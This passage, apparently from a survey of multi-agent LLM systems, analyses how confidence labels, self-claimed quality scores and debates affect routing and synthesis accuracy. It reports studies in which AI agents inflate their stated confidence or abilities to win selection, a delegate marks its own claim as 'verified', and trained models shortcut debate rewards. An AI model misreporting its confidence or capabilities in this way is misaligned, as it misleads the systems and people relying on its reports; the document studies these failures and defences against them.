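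However, delegates who are equal on average may be unequal on a particular question. Suppose three delegates each know half of the subject very well and mostly guess at the other half, so that each is right 99% of the time on the first half, 61% on the second and 80% overall. If the half each delegate knows is independent of the halves the others know, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Weighting each answer correctly by the delegate's confidence in it raises this to 95.1%. A general quality score would add nothing, because all three delegates would score 80%. This is a reason to prefer labels about the answer to labels about the agent, provided that the delegates can tell what they know from what they are guessing.

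### Free information and misplaced trust

There is a general argument that labels can't lower the expected accuracy of a chooser who knows how often they are false. Such a chooser can pick the best way of combining the answers for each label it might see. Since one of the options is to combine them the same way whatever the labels say, the choice can't do worse on average than ignoring them. In symbols, with L for the labels, r for a rule for combining answers and Acc for accuracy,

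Σ P(L) × max_r Acc(r | L) ≥ max_r Σ P(L) × Acc(r | L)

where both sums run over all possible labels. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the principle behind it: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, for any choice and any free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. One of Hosiasson's two versions shows that a chooser with more information never ends up with smaller actual gains if the probabilities guiding its choices match the real frequencies. A synthesizer that treats C's claim as 99% reliable breaks that assumption, and it loses because it trusts the label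 more than it should.

A chooser that knew how often C's 99% labels were right would discount them. Suppose half of these labels are genuine, perhaps because C had the signed contract open, and C is right only 55% of the time on the other half. Answers with the label are then right 77% of the time, and their proper weight is ln(0.77 / 0.23) = 1.21 instead of 4.60. With A and B as before, the weighted choice becomes a majority vote, which is right on 90.3% of the questions where the label appears. A synthesizer that takes the label at face value chooses C's answer and is right on 77% of them. C should overrule the other two only if more than about 93% of its 99% labels are genuine.

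A "verified" mark reduces this discount. Suppose that genuine 99% labels always carry the mark, and that the reader believes a check stops 95% of the false ones. The reader then expects only 0.05 / 1.05, or 4.8%, of marked labels to be false. It therefore expects C's answer to be right 96.9% of the time, above the 95.8% threshold, and lets C overrule A and B. If the check works as believed, this decision is correct and gains 0.8 points over a majority vote. If there is no check and every false label carries the mark too, half of the marked labels are still false, and accuracy falls from 90.3% to 77%.

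The careful reader's discount had already made the inflated score harmless, but the reader dropped the discount because of the mark. If it had accounted for C being able to write the mark itself, it would have ignored the mark and kept the discount. In this example, a real check adds less than one point, while trusting a check that never happened loses thirteen.

Good's result also requires the chooser to use the information properly. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the proof also assumes the chooser is *certain* it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. His example is a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on the horses and may be lying or clueless. In principle you can listen and then ignore the advice, but if you suspect that you would be taken in, it can be rational to walk away, even if listening has no other downside.

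The case for withholding labels can be even stronger for the designer of a multi-agent system. Good noted in 1974 that his argument fails when one person decides what another should learn before making a choice, as a designer does for the synthesizer. A designer who expects the synthesizer to take a 99% confidence score at face value may reasonably hide the scores, even though a perfect reasoner would want them.

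Schwarz lists further conditions, including that seeking the information must not change the facts one is deciding about. Labels can violate this if delegates learn that the combining model favors high numbers and start to report higher ones. The information must also be free, whereas labels take up tokens.

### What the calculation assumes

All the percentages above assume that mistakes are independent. If A and B had copied their answers from the same page, their agreement would deserve less weight than the formula gives it, as a later section discusses. Dependence can also make disagreement better evidence than agreement. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time. A 2–1 vote is then good evidence for the majority's answer, but a unanimous vote is always wrong, even though weighted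 voting would treat it as the strongest evidence.

Even an honest and exact confidence score may leave out information the combining model needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a connector order where one agent knows which of two types the customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. Each can only report a 50% chance that the types match, and no weighting of the two reports can determine whether they do, but sharing the types can. In their experiments on such orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, and passing on the underlying facts gave 60. When the agents had independent sensor readings instead, the probabilities were enough to recover the exact answer in all 32 cases. The contract example from the beginning is closer to the connector case, so the delegate that read the amendment helps more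 by quoting the clause than by reporting 84%.

The formula also assumes that the delegates' accuracy is known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) notes that Nitzan and Paroush's result does not cover accuracies estimated from past answers. The error can be extreme when records are short. A delegate that has answered ten questions, all correctly, has an estimated accuracy of 100%. Its weight is therefore infinite, and it would overrule any number of others. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before calculating, which gives 11 out of 12 and a weight of 2.40.

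Two other assumptions are easier to relax. If yes is more likely than no beforehand, the log-odds of yes are added to the sum like another vote. If there are more than two possible answers and a mistaken delegate is equally likely to pick any wrong one, the proof in *Beyond Majority Voting* implies a weight of ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)), where K is the number of options. On a question with four options, C's weight rises from 0.20 to 1.30 because being right 55% of the time is well above the 25% expected from guessing.

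The hardest assumption to meet is that the reader follows the formula. A language model may give a label too much or too little weight, and the break-even rates then no longer apply. Even with all the information in its prompt, a model may not use it well. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a model had to look up an entry in a complete table of 1,024 entries, given in compressed form. It got 22 of 25 right, and all 25 only when it had eight times as much room for reasoning. For questions with a fixed set of answers, a designer can avoid the problem by having an ordinary program do the weighting, as Chu and Shen did with the agents' probabilities. The arithmetic will then be correct, but a program that treats C's 99% as accurate will still be right only 55% of the time.

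## Choosing delegates by the quality they claim

Many systems send each task to a single delegate, which costs less than the setup discussed so far, where every delegate answers and a synthesizer combines the answers. A *router* chooses the delegate, and the simplest rule is to pick the one with the highest quality score. If delegates score themselves, this rule can send every task to one that inflates its score, and there is no second answer to compare with its own.

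Delegates A, B and C from the worked calculation are right on 85%, 80% and 55% of questions. C had to claim more than 95.8% accuracy to outvote the other two, but a router that picks the delegate with the highest claimed accuracy would send C all the work if it claimed only 86%, one point above A's honest score.

| C's claimed accuracy | Router picks the highest claim | Weighted vote of all three |
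|---|---|---|
| 55% (true) | 85% right | 85% right |
| 86% | 55% right | 83.95% right |
| 95% | 55% right | 83.95% right |
| 99% | 55% right | 55% right |

A router that ignored the scores and chose at random would be right on 73.3% of questions, the average of the three delegates.

### Prakash's simulation

Prakash examined this situation in his later paper, *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*. He simulated ten delegates, each with a true quality and a claimed one. Seven made honest claims with small errors, and three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45. He then ran 100 tasks with each of three routers and repeated the comparison on ten tasks with Anthropic's Claude models.

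| Router's choice | Average quality, simulation | Average score, Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest attested quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

In the simulation, the router did worse with self-claimed scores than with no information. Prakash calls this a provenance paradox, the same name he gives a different effect in his synthesis experiment. That experiment combined an inflated score with a false report of a check. The router receives only a score, so the simulation isolates the effect of inflation, but on choosing a delegate rather than on combining answers.

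### When claims do worse than chance

Let q be a delegate's true quality and b the amount it adds, so that it claims q + b. The router picks the delegate w with the highest claim. Random choice gives the average quality of the pool, q̄. Claimed scores therefore do harm when

q_w < q̄

If several delegates tie for first place, or the top delegate changes because their claims vary, q_w is their average quality, weighted by how many tasks each receives. So the delegates with the highest claims must be worse on average than the pool. Inflated claims alone don't guarantee this, since a good delegate that exaggerates may only win tasks it should have received anyway.

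The necessary amount of inflation follows from the router's rule. To win, w has to claim at least as much as the best delegate. If the best delegate doesn't understate its quality, then

q_w + b_w ≥ q_best, and so q_w ≥ q_best − b_w

Compared with always using the best delegate, the router loses at most the winner's inflation, b_w. It can do worse than chance only if b_w is greater than the gap between the best delegate's quality and the pool average, q_best − q̄. In Prakash's pool, the best delegate had a quality of about 0.95 and the average was 0.68, so the inflation had to exceed about 0.27, and his inflators added more than that. If claims can't exceed 1, a delegate that adds 0.35 or more has a true quality of at most 0.65, which is below the pool average, so any inflator that won the work was bound to do worse than chance.

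Honest errors in the claims do much less harm. If every claim is within 0.02 of the delegate's true quality, the router loses at most 0.04 in quality, which happens when the best delegate understates its quality by 0.02 and the chosen one overstates its own by 0.02. Picking the highest claim favours delegates that happen to overstate their quality, but if the errors are small, the chosen delegate is still nearly as good as the best.

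Prakash also varied the share of inflators and the size of the inflation in a sensitivity test with 36 configurations. Self-claimed routing was worse than random in 10 of them, mostly those with at least 30% inflators and medium to large inflation. This fits the formula, because small inflation can't lift a poor delegate above the best one, and having few inflators makes it less likely that any of them will rank above the best delegate.

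Prakash writes in the abstract that the paradox emerges reliably when dishonest delegates are present, but it appeared in only 10 of 36 configurations, which is too few to support "reliably". In the other 26, claimed scores were at least as good as no scores, even though the router took them at face value. The count also doesn't estimate how often the paradox would occur in real systems, because that depends on which configurations occur in practice.

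### What the "attested" result shows

The 0.95 for attested routing is less informative than it looks because the router received the delegates' true quality, the same figures that determined how well they did on the tasks. Choosing the delegate with the highest true quality gives the highest average quality by construction. Real attested scores contain errors, which the simulation leaves out.

Prakash also reports that attested routing beats random choice by 9.51 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but the figures in his results table give about 2.2. The two methods' scores differ by 0.27, so a d of 9.51 would require a standard deviation of about 0.03. The 9.51 may belong to the comparison with self-claimed routing, where the difference is 0.40 and both routers keep choosing much the same delegates, so their scores vary little. In any case, an effect size from a simulation depends mostly on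 how much randomness the programmer put in.

The Claude test leaves it unclear whether attestation helps with real models. Attested routing only matched random choice, apparently because the delegates differed too little on these ten tasks for accurate scores to matter. The harm from self-claimed routing is just as uncertain, since a gap of 0.40 over ten tasks is four points in total, and one poor answer could account for it.

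### A contract sent to the wrong reviewer

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real models in *EAIR*, a set of simulated workplaces for studying failures between agents. A router had to choose one of three delegates to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Each delegate rated its own ability and estimated how long the review would take. Only the legal delegate could open the company's policies. Without them, the contract's most serious defect, a clause that let subcontractors handle data in any country, looked unremarkable. The same model played every role in each run, and the researchers repeated the test with ten models.

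The router bypassed the legal delegate in 149 of 240 runs (62%), with rates ranging from 17% to 92% across models. The general analyst received 57% of the reviews and found the decisive defect in 35% of them, while the legal delegate received 38% and found it in 84%.

Inflated self-ratings don't explain this result, although it resembles Prakash's paradox. Ma and colleagues also had each delegate review the contract alone and compared its self-rating with its actual score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The commercial delegate overrated itself most, by 0.148 on average, but received only about 5% of the reviews. The general analyst, which received most of the reviews, underrated itself by only 0.001. Its rating was accurate on average across the contract's three defects, but the average didn't show its weakness on the one that required the policies.

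The deadline had more influence. The researchers had instructed the legal delegate to estimate several days, while the router had to finish within 12 hours. They also changed one condition at a time, with 30 runs for each:

| Condition | Contracts sent to the wrong reviewer |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% |
| No incentive to win work | 63% |
| One round of competing bids | 60% |
| Attested list of abilities added to the prompt | 53% |
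| No time pressure on the router | 20% |

The attested list helped, but the router still chose the wrong reviewer in more than half of the runs. The list was free text in the router's prompt, next to a deadline and a warning about an earlier delay. A program that excluded every delegate lacking access to the policies would have avoided the mistake without needing a quality score.

Most of these errors did not lead to the approval of a bad contract. Later steps usually kept some sign of risk or stopped the contract at approval, and the failure got past all of them in only 6 of the 240 runs. A system that used the chosen delegate's answer directly would lack that protection.

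### Why a delegate would inflate

Prakash programmed his inflators to exaggerate. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, offers an economic reason to expect exaggeration in open networks, where anyone can list or hire an agent. The title refers to George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay an average price, which drives owners of good cars out of the market. Likewise, a developer who spends money on making an agent reliable gains nothing if others can publish the same description of an unreliable agent for free. In Mittal's model, developers then stop investing in quality, and average quality falls to that of the worst agents.

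The argument concerns developers, who receive the money. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models themselves inflate their confidence when a high number brings them work. For each of 200 web searches, six agents had each found a candidate document and stated how likely it was to be relevant. The researchers kept the documents and evidence fixed and asked each agent for its confidence again. In one condition, the prompt told the agent that the two agents with the highest confidence would be selected and would benefit from being selected.

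On average, the agents reported confidence 0.218 higher than they did after a neutral request to report again. Of those whose original confidence was too low for selection, 95.8% now reported enough to pass the original cutoff. Their evidence hadn't changed, so better-calibrated beliefs wouldn't have prevented this.

However, the prompt explained the reward, and agents in ordinary systems may never learn how the router chooses. Models seem to respond to such rules when they know them. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents reported their preferences to systems that assign participants to places. They misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, where misreporting can get a participant a better place.

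An average increase of 0.218 is below the 0.27 needed for harm in Prakash's pool, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. As with weighted votes, inflating every delegate's claim equally would not change the router's choice. But claims can't exceed 1, so good delegates have less room to exaggerate than poor ones. Widespread inflation therefore pushes the claims together near the top of the scale, where the router has little basis for choosing between delegates.

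### Scoring rules that reward honesty

One response is to pay or rate delegates according to how well their confidence matches the outcome. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected score to a delegate that reports what it believes. Zhou and colleagues use a form of the Brier score:

S = 1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the reported confidence, and y is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. If a delegate estimates that its answer has a 60% chance of being right, its expected score under that estimate is 0.76 if it reports 0.60, 0.75 if it reports 0.70, and 0.61 if it reports 0.99. In general, overstating confidence by d lowers the expected score by d².

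This works as long as the delegate cares only about the score. Once a higher report also brings work, it can afford to lose some of the score. If being selected is worth B to the delegate, and the score counts with weight η, exaggerating by d pays whenever d is enough to win selection and

B > η × d²

Suppose the delegate's actual confidence is 0.60 and it must report 0.65 to be selected. Exaggerating by 0.05 lowers its expected score by only 0.0025 points. To deter this, a point would have to be worth 400 times as much as the job. Even that wouldn't deter a delegate that needed to exaggerate by only 0.01, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the exaggeration while the value of the job stays the same.

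The experiment showed this weakness. When the researchers added the Brier score to the reward for selection, agents raised their confidence by only 0.070, but 51.6% of those below the cutoff crossed it. When the researchers also gave agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed, apparently because the tool helped them find the exaggeration that would increase their expected payoff.

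Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have a stake in the decision their forecast influences. The remedy is to compensate for that stake, which in routing means deducting the job's exact value to the selected delegate from that delegate's reward. The delegate is then indifferent to being selected, and the proper score is again its only reason to prefer one report over another. With this rule and the same calculator, only 2.1% of agents below the cutoff crossed it, and reports differed from the original confidence by 0.007 on average.

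Zhou and colleagues propose a more elaborate version that also rewards a selected delegate for a right answer and deducts the value that others lose when it takes their place. An exaggeration that changes the selection then lowers the delegate's payoff more, so small errors in calculating the payoff are less likely to lead it to exaggerate. The agents' reports were slightly less accurate than with compensation alone, but only 0.8% crossed the cutoff.

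Both rules depend on the designer knowing what selection is worth to a delegate. With a 5% error in that estimate, compensation alone led to the same selection as honest reports in only about 15% of cases, and the more elaborate rule did so in 46.5%. An outside developer may value a job for the customer data or publicity it brings, which the designer can't observe. The rules also don't cover delegates that collude.

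Someone must also check which answers were right, including some from delegates that were not selected. The designer can check a random sample and scale up the rewards to make up for the unchecked answers. This keeps the average incentive the same but makes individual payments vary more. With 10% of answers checked, the variance of payments was 15 times as high as with full checking in one test and 30 times as high in another. More than half of the rounds had no checks.

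### Track records

A router that uses track records doesn't need to estimate what a job is worth. It ignores what delegates claim and ranks them by how often their past answers were right. Even short records can be useful. Suppose one delegate is right on 90% of tasks and another on 70%. If each has ten checked answers and the router picks the one with more right, choosing at random when they tie, it picks the better delegate about 87% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 87.4%, compared with 80% for choosing at random and 90% for always picking the better delegate. With 30 checked answers each, it picks the better delegate about 98% of the time.

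Delegates that greatly overstate their accuracy can make routing worse than chance, but they are also the easiest to detect. A delegate that claims 95% accuracy but is right on only 55% of tasks has a 73% chance of making at least four mistakes in ten tasks. For a delegate that is right 95% of the time, the chance is about one in a thousand. The router could therefore keep using claims for new delegates and drop any delegate whose early results clearly contradict its claim.

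A track record discourages overclaiming only if a bad record hurts an agent more than the false claim helped it. Mittal writes this condition as c > g, where g is the gain from overclaiming and c is the cost of sustaining the claim through tests and repeated work. In his simulation, overclaiming nearly disappeared once c exceeded g, though he notes that this only illustrates the model's assumptions. A developer who can register a new agent under a new name after every failure keeps c low. Requiring new agents to pass tasks with known answers raises c, because a poor agent needs more attempts to pass, but it also makes entry harder for good agents.

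Records also go out of date when a developer replaces the model behind an agent with a cheaper one but keeps the agent's name and history. Mittal suggests that a change of model should invalidate the earlier evidence and trigger new tests. This works only if the developer discloses the change or the router detects a drop in results.

Reputation may encourage agents to improve, but they can also compete on price. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Gemini-2.5 spent 13% of its rounds on training to build its reputation. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, and won most of its bids by charging much less than the posted budget.

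A router that always picks the delegate with the best record also gets new evidence only about the delegates it uses. A good delegate that fails its first two tasks may never get a third, so its poor record is never corrected. To correct such errors, the router has to keep sending some tasks to delegates that look worse and accept somewhat poorer answers on them.

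## Debates and votes in which models state their confidence

A system that collects several answers to the same question can let the delegates read each other's answers and revise their own, or it can take a vote. In either case, it can also pass on how confident each delegate is. Experiments with such systems show how useful confidence scores are when nobody has falsified them and no label marks them as checked, which Prakash's synthesis experiment did not show.

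### How ConfMAD works

In a *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, added confidence scores to this procedure and called the result ConfMAD. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, debated with one partner at a time, either Meta's Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. A debate has four steps:

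1. Each model answers the question on its own and gives its reasons. Each answer gets a confidence score from 0 to 100.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads both answers with their reasons and scores, and answers again with a new score. Its partner then does the same, with GPT-4o-mini's new answer in view.
3. Both models repeat step 2, which makes three rounds in total.
4. The system returns the answer of the model with the higher final score.

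The scores come from one of two sources. In one version the prompt simply asks the model for a number. In the other, the system calculates the score from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets √0.72, or about 85%.

Lin and Hooi tested raw scores and several ways of correcting them. The most reliable correction was Platt scaling, which turns a raw score s into

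1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

The system fits A and B for each model on separate questions with known answers. If A is 4 and B is −2.6, for example, a raw 95% becomes 77% and a raw 70% becomes 55%. A Platt-scaled score is partly verified, because the scaling depends on how the model's earlier scores compared with the right answers, so only the raw scores can be used to test how useful unverified confidence is.

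One of the printed debates, about which crops people grew at Yangshao sites in ancient China, shows how models use confidence scores in their arguments. GPT-4o-mini chose beans, millet and maize, with a score of 71. Llama chose millet, cabbage and rice, with a score of 85, and pointed out that maize comes from the Americas. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in the next round and gave both the argument and the scores as reasons. In the last round it cited Llama's "high confidence score of 92", although Llama's scores had been 85 and 84.

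### Raw confidence compared with none

The tests covered hard arithmetic (BIGGSM), mixed reasoning tasks (BBH), multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Partner of GPT-4o-mini | Task | No confidence | Raw token probability | Raw stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | BIGGSM | 62.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 |
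| Llama-3.1-70B | BBH | 73.0 | 74.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | 78.3 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH | 69.3 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Phi-4 | BIGGSM | 69.3 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Phi-4 | BBH | 73.8 | 77.8 | 76.0 |
| Phi-4 | MMLU | 80.5 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
| Phi-4 | MATH | 75.5 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

Debates with raw confidence scores did better than debates without scores in 14 of 16 comparisons, by about 2 points on average. The exceptions are stated confidence on BIGGSM with Llama and token probability on MMLU with Phi. Many of the differences are small, and BIGGSM had only 400 test questions, so even a 6-point gap there could be chance. But BBH and MMLU had 2,000 questions each, and three of the gains on them (3.3, 4.0 and 4.6 points) are larger than chance would easily produce. The 16 comparisons are not independent, because each no-confidence result appears in two of them.

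This counts against the general claim that confidence without verification is worse than no confidence. Nobody had checked the raw scores, and they were far from accurate, with a calibration error of 14 to 39 points on the final answers, but the debates still improved. Platt scaling raised the average gain from about 2 points to about 3.5, so more than half of the benefit was available without any checking. Prakash's experiment tested a deliberately inflated score with a false mark on one delegate, which differs from a debate between two models that are both somewhat overconfident.

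However, the comparison also changed the rule for choosing the final answer. Without scores, the system took a majority vote and picked an answer at random when two debaters disagreed. With scores, it picked the more confident debater's answer. The gain could therefore come from a better way to settle disagreements rather than from a better debate.

The results for individual debaters show that this is not the main explanation, at least for Platt-scaled scores. Both debaters gave more correct final answers than in debates without scores, on every task and with both kinds of score. If the system had still chosen at random between debaters who disagreed, its accuracy would equal the average of the two debaters' accuracies. On that basis, the debaters' own improvement added about 3.2 points, and choosing the more confident debater added only about 0.6. Lin and Hooi do not report individual results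 for raw scores, so the same calculation isn't possible for those scores.

Some of the debaters' improvement may come from being told to recheck answers rather than from the scores themselves. Only the prompt with scores included instructions to pay special attention to them and to recheck any answer with a low score. A debate with the same instructions but randomly shuffled scores would show how much the scores contribute.

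The gains were also smaller when all three models debated together, although that test used only 400 questions per task. The smaller gains matter for synthesis, where three or more delegates are common.

### Scores on different scales

Lin and Hooi also counted how often the right model had the higher score when one model was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. They call this share the win rate. If W is the win rate and D the share of all questions on which such a disagreement occurs, then choosing the more confident model instead of tossing a coin raises accuracy by

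D × (W − ½)

The figures for GPT-4o-mini and Phi on the 2,000 MMLU questions, with scores from token probabilities, are:

| Scores | Round | Disagreements with different scores | Win rate | Effect of choosing the more confident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | First | 212 | 61% | +1.2 points |
| Raw | Second | 99 | 27% | −1.1 points |
| Platt-scaled | First | 394 | 67% | +3.3 points |
| Platt-scaled | Second | 174 | 57% | +0.7 points |

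Raw scores were somewhat useful at first. A round later, the right model had the higher score in only 27% of the remaining disagreements, so the system would have done better to choose the less confident model. This is one of the two cases where raw confidence did worse than none. (The stated confidence of the same pair held up much better, with win rates of 67% and 62%.)

The debate itself probably causes part of the fall. A model that is unsure and wrong tends to switch to a confident opponent's answer, which removes many of the cases where the scores point to the right answer. In the disagreements that remain, the wrong model is more often confident. Platt-scaled scores also lost much of their value after a round of debate.

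The other cause is that two models can use the same scale differently. In the clearest example, BIGGSM with Phi, the model that was right had the higher raw token-probability score in 22 of 98 first-round disagreements (22%), but after Platt scaling it had the higher score in 84 of 103 (82%). Platt scaling preserves the order of each model's scores as long as A is positive, so such a large change must come almost entirely from how one model's scores compare with the other's.

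The models' separate results suggest why the raw and scaled scores performed so differently. Alone, Phi got 76.0% of the BIGGSM questions right and GPT-4o-mini 62.8%, a difference of about 53 questions out of 400. If exactly one of them was right on about 100 questions, Phi was right on roughly 76 of those and GPT-4o-mini on 24. On those questions, always choosing GPT-4o-mini's answer would give a win rate of about 24%, and always choosing Phi's would give about 76%. The raw scores did about as well as always choosing GPT-4o-mini, and the scaled scores did slightly better than always choosing Phi.

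Calibration seems to have helped here mostly by showing which model was better at arithmetic. A general quality score for each model would show the same thing, and the scaled scores added little information about individual answers. The debate was not worth holding on this task, since its best version reached 74.8%, less than Phi alone.

The system has to convert the delegates' confidence scores to a common scale before showing them to the synthesizer, or at least report how often each delegate has been right at its stated level of confidence.

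The conversion can also lower accuracy. Lin and Hooi tested histogram binning, which sorts scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its range. With stated confidence on BIGGSM and Phi as the partner, accuracy was 67.5% with binned scores, 70.8% with raw scores and 69.3% with no scores. Each calibration model was specific to one dataset, and Lin and Hooi did not test whether a conversion fitted on one kind of question works on another.

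### When confidence moves a debate towards the truth

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why confidence can help. It starts from a 2025 result by Choi, Zhu and Li about debates between copies of the same model. In this theory, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of every answer it has just read, including its own.

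Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with a probability of 60%. Five such agents give three right answers on average. The expected new belief is then

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.60

A single debate can raise or lower the agents' belief in the correct answer, but on average the belief doesn't change, which makes it a *martingale*. In this theory, debate doesn't systematically make the agents more accurate, and any advantage over a single model comes from counting their votes.

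Zhu and colleagues then have each agent add the confidence attached to an answer instead of adding one:

new belief = (a + confidence on right answers) / (S + confidence on all answers)

Here a is the old count for the right answer and S is the old total. If right answers come with a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the expected belief in the example rises from 0.60 to about 0.63 after one round and keeps rising in further rounds. By the theorem, the expected belief never falls, and sometimes rises, if confidence is positively correlated with correctness.

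The condition requires discrimination, meaning that agents report higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong, but it doesn't require calibration. If every answer comes with the same confidence, the belief stays at 0.60 on average, even if that confidence matches the agents' accuracy. An overconfident agent that says 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong meets the condition, so the debate still helps, but the expected belief rises only to 0.607 because the two numbers are so close.

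If wrong answers get the higher confidence, the debate moves away from the truth. In the example, the expected belief falls to 0.57 when confidence is 0.5 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from the same formula, and the win rate of 27% shows that confidence can be higher on the wrong answer in disagreements that survive a round of debate. A falsified score has the same effect on a single answer.

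The proof has a gap because it treats the average of a ratio as equal to the ratio of the averages. For example, suppose two agents start with a count of a quarter for each of two answers. Their right answers carry a confidence of 1 in 60% of cases and almost 0 in the rest, while their wrong answers always carry 0.5. Right answers then have higher confidence on average, but the expected belief falls from 50% to about 48%. The gap matters less as the starting counts grow, and it doesn't affect the other examples here. A correct version of the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than positive correlation.

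The assumption that all agents are identical is a bigger limitation in practice. Copies of one model use the same scale, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem that GPT-4o-mini and Phi had. The theory also leaves out the content of the arguments, which can matter more than the scores. In a debate that Zhu and colleagues print, five agents had to say what phase the Moon is in when it sets at noon. Two said waning crescent, with confidence scores of 2 and 3 out of 10, two said full, with 3 each, and one said third quarter, with 2. Adding up the scores would select the full Moon. After reading the arguments, one agent switched from full to third quarter, the correct answer, and raised its confidence from 3 to 8.

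### Training models to state and use confidence

The theorem requires stated confidence to correlate with correctness, but this correlation is weak in models without additional training. Zhu and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers on a set of hard questions. The AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, was 0.58 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore trained both models in two stages using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

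In the first stage the models learned to state their confidence. The reward was proportional to

z × ln(w) + (1 − z) × ln(1 − w)

where w is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% scores −0.11, a wrong answer at 60% scores −0.92, and a wrong answer at 90% scores −2.30. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident mistakes more severely. The first attempt failed because the questions were too easy. The models were often right with full confidence, so there was little to learn from, and the researchers switched to questions that the models got right about half the time.

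In the second stage, the models practised revising their answers after reading those of others, with rewards for both correctness and well-placed confidence. They soon took a shortcut, giving only a final answer without discussing the others' answers. Zhu and colleagues then added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This restored the discussion, though a model can write "I agree" without having considered the other answers.

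Stated confidence became more useful after the first stage. Its AUROC rose to about 0.75 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama, while its calibration error fell from 22 to 15 points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama. How often a model repeated the same answer was still a better guide to whether that answer was right, with an AUROC of about 0.85 for both models, but measuring this requires many runs for each question.

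Zhu and colleagues then had five copies of each trained model debate for five rounds on six benchmarks. Debate with confidence was more accurate than a majority vote among five untrained copies in 11 of 12 cases, by 1.9 points on average. The gains ranged from almost nothing on school mathematics with Qwen to 6.2 points on graduate-level science questions with Llama. Ordinary debate, without confidence or training, was less accurate than the vote in 9 of 12 cases, by 2.8 points on average. That is worse than the theory alone would suggest. One likely reason is that the copies become more alike as they debate, which makes their final vote less informative.

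Training on right answers might have helped even without confidence scores, so the researchers also trained a version with no reward for confidence. A fair comparison requires both versions to start from the same deliberately varied set of first answers. Under that condition, the version with confidence was more accurate in 11 of 12 cases, by about 1.4 points on average. This gain is the best estimate of what confidence itself contributed, and it is modest for a method that needs thousands of training questions and access to the model's weights.

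### Votes weighted by confidence

A vote is simpler than a debate and closer to what many synthesizers do. Two studies from 2026 found that weighting votes by stated confidence made practically no difference.

In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) had a council of three models judge whether 1,500 claims were true, with three runs per claim. The models were Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The council's stated confidence averaged 83%, and it was right 73% of the time.

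| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Each model has one vote | 73.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 73.2% |
| The model with the best record decides alone | 74.4% |
| Evidence weighted by each model's measured reliability | 75.1% |

The weighted vote had almost no chance to differ from the plain one, so this does not show that the stated confidence was uninformative. If the system adds up the confidence on each side, a lone dissenter among three models wins only when its confidence exceeds the other two combined. On a true-or-false question, a model that is less than 50% sure of one answer should give the other. The other two models' confidence therefore adds up to at least 100%, and the dissenter can never win. Weights based on log-odds don't have this limit. A dissenter at 95% has a weight of 2.94 and outvotes two models at 75%, whose combined weight is 2.20. Log-odds weights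 would let confidence affect the outcome, but with overconfident models the result could well be worse.

Weighting votes by each model's measured reliability beat the plain vote by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.4). The method uses about 25 questions with known answers to estimate how often each model supports the truth, and it ignores the models' stated confidence. It beat simply following the best model by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which model to trust.

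Stated confidence was still somewhat useful as a warning to the reader. A system that uses vote share as its confidence reports 100% whenever the council is unanimous, but unanimous councils were wrong 18% of the time. Vote share had a calibration error of 16 points, compared with 12 for the winning side's average stated confidence. The reliability method reduced the error to less than 2 points.

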